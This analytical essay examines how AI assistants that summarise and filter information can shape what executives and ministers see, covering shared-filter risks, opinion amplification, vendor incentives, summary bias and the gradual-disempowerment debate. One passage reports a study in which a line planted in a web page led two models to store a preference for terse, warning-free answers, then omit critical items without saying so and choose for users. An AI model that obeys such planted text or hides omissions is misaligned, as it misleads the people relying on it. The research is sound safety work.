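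The model also assumes that principals know whether they are informed, which fails when a summary omits something they need to know. A chief executive who reads five accurate lines about closing a plant, with no mention of the missing permit, may feel fully informed and decide without consulting anyone. The executive has then taken real authority back from the staff, but part of it has gone to whatever determined the content of those five lines.

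An assistant is most likely to strengthen a leader's authority when the leader asks it specific questions and can open the documents it finds. A daily briefing that the leader reads passively helps much less.

### When many organizations use the same filter

Suppose a supplier sends 100 hospitals a dull notice about a faulty pump, and each hospital's assistant has a 10% chance of burying it. If the assistants make mistakes independently, about ten hospitals will miss the notice. The other ninety will act on it, and some of the ten will probably hear about the fault from them.

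If all 100 hospitals use exactly the same filter, there is a 90% chance that every hospital sees the notice and a 10% chance that none does. The average number that miss it is still ten, but if they all miss it, no hospital can warn the others. Measuring the miss rate at one hospital wouldn't detect this risk, because the rate is the same whether or not the hospitals share a filter.

Real organizations fall in between. Two hospitals with the same product have different instructions, filing rules and mail histories. Assistants from different companies also differ in what they emphasize, as Carvão and colleagues found when models scored the same policies. One advantage of a shared flaw is that a single hospital's test can expose it for everyone and a single update can fix it. This works only if hospitals share their test results or the vendor acts on them.

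Small biases could also build up as people read and rewrite one another's work. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examines this on social networks. The researchers had AI models from five families draft and improve posts on 13 contested topics. They then used a mathematical model and simulations of AI altering the opinions people express and see, and found that the network can amplify a small bias into a much larger shift in average opinion.

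Suppose, as a simplification, that opinions run from 0 to 1 and each person's opinion is 80% what they hear from others and 20% their own starting view. If AI moves everything they hear upward by 0.05, the average opinion settles at a distance d above where it began, where d = 0.8 × (d + 0.05). This gives d = 0.2, four times the original bias.

The same thing could happen among managers who read one another's AI-written memos and then write their own with an assistant. The effect should be weaker where people regularly check their views against sales figures or test results. Nobody appears to have measured it in a group of companies or ministries.

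### Deliberate steering, commercial incentives and unintended bias

No vendor in the cases described earlier deliberately hid a matter from a leader. The evidence that outsiders can steer an assistant is stronger. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on 100 everyday decisions about health, money, law and other subjects. In one test, the user asked the assistant to summarize a web page that contained a line addressed to AI assistants. Each time, two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro, recorded that the user wanted very short answers and no warnings. Afterward, 93% of Gemini's answers and 84% of DeepSeek's lacked a critical item, nearly always without a notice that something was missing.

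The same two models also began making choices for the user. One model picked an option in 80% of the decisions that depended on the user's own values and the other in 95%, which neither had ever done when its memory was neutral. A supplier could in principle plant such a line in a document sent to a chief executive, and the line could also affect briefings unrelated to the supplier. An office can reduce the risk by reviewing the assistant's stored preferences or turning its memory off.

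Some of this can happen without an attacker. When users had said they preferred brevity, the models did not disclose 78% to 96% of their omissions. Many executives ask for short briefings, and they could add that the assistant should never omit a warning to save space.

Commercial incentives are easier to document than their effects. On October 16, 2026, Google added an exception to the statement in its privacy policy that it does not use the contents of Gmail, Drive or Photos to personalize ads. According to *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026), the exception applies when users choose to make this data available to other Google services that support personalized ads. The policy's example is Personal Intelligence, which adults can turn on for a personal Google account to let Gemini and Google Search draw on their mail and files.

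Google still does not use Gmail content to personalize ads by default, as Sood (2026) points out in *Google makes a privacy policy exception*. Users can disconnect the apps, but data that Google has already saved may remain in their search history. Shah (2026) rightly says in *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?* that the change weakens one of Google's oldest privacy promises. But the change affects which ads people see, and isn't evidence that advertisers influence how Gmail ranks mail. It also seems not to affect work accounts. It would matter more if an executive forwarded company mail to a personal account, or if Google later let advertising affect what an assistant brings to a user's attention.

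Microsoft has a different incentive. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of Copilot customers who pay according to use grew by more than 75% in the quarter that ended in September. Unlike a vendor that charges a flat fee, one that charges for use earns more if its assistant suggests twenty tasks instead of two, which conflicts with a leader's interest in seeing only what matters. There is no evidence that this has affected what Copilot suggests, and customers who watch their bills have reason to resist extra tasks.

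The most direct evidence is for unintended bias. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four models' summaries of product reviews and news interviews. The summaries changed the overall sentiment of the original in 21.86% of cases. The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues), tested more kinds of model and put the figure at 26.42%. The models were small or old by current standards, so newer assistants may do better.

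The changes in the earlier version went in different directions. Positive reviews most often became neutral, while news interviews mostly shifted from negative to neutral or from neutral to negative. These errors don't seem deliberate, and a vendor would struggle to use them to promote anything. But a neutral summary of an alarming report could still mislead a board.

Such errors can also be hard to fix. In one attempt, the researchers had a model summarize the beginning, middle and end of each review separately. This increased the overall coverage of the source but also raised the share of summaries that favored the beginning over the middle from 7% to 15.1%. A vendor trying to improve its product could make the same kind of trade-off and unintentionally change which facts leaders see.

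On this evidence, leaders who rely on assistants are giving up some control over what they see, but it is much less clear that vendors are gaining that control.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies a more ambitious version of the argument to whole societies. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government through a series of small steps, without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile AI. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. As AI takes over more of that work, institutions have less need to respond to human interests, and competition penalizes those that hold back from using AI. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to resist losing it in another. For example, companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to influence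 government rules. Kulveit and colleagues think that this could end in an existential catastrophe, and that preventing it will take research, regulation and international coordination.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this account along with a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which AI gradually erodes economic and political systems until they are at risk of collapse. It points out that such scenarios assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people steadily lose influence. But people react when something goes wrong. A legislature can ban a product, a board can go back to paper, and voters can remove a government that lets software run its private office. A convincing scenario has to explain why these reactions would fail or come too late.

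The assistants in these cases fit part of Kulveit and colleagues' description. Organizations adopted them one at a time, usually to save a little time, and no one decided that software should help choose what ministers read. Each step was reasonable for the people who took it. The possible loss of skill among junior staff would also fit, because it would make further adoption easier and reversal harder.

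But organizations have reversed course several times. The European Parliament switched features off, DSIT closed Redbox, and the State Department changed models. These reversals show that the institutions could still act, though none happened because someone discovered that a leader was missing important information. Microsoft's cancelled change to Outlook's search box comes closer to such a case, but users could see that problem for themselves.

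Leaders also keep their formal authority, and most of the documented assistants are used by staff who can still read the sources. There is no public evidence that a ministry or company has become less responsive to people because an assistant filters its leader's reading. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario would look more plausible if an office tried to stop using its assistant and found that nobody there could still sort the mail or write the briefings.
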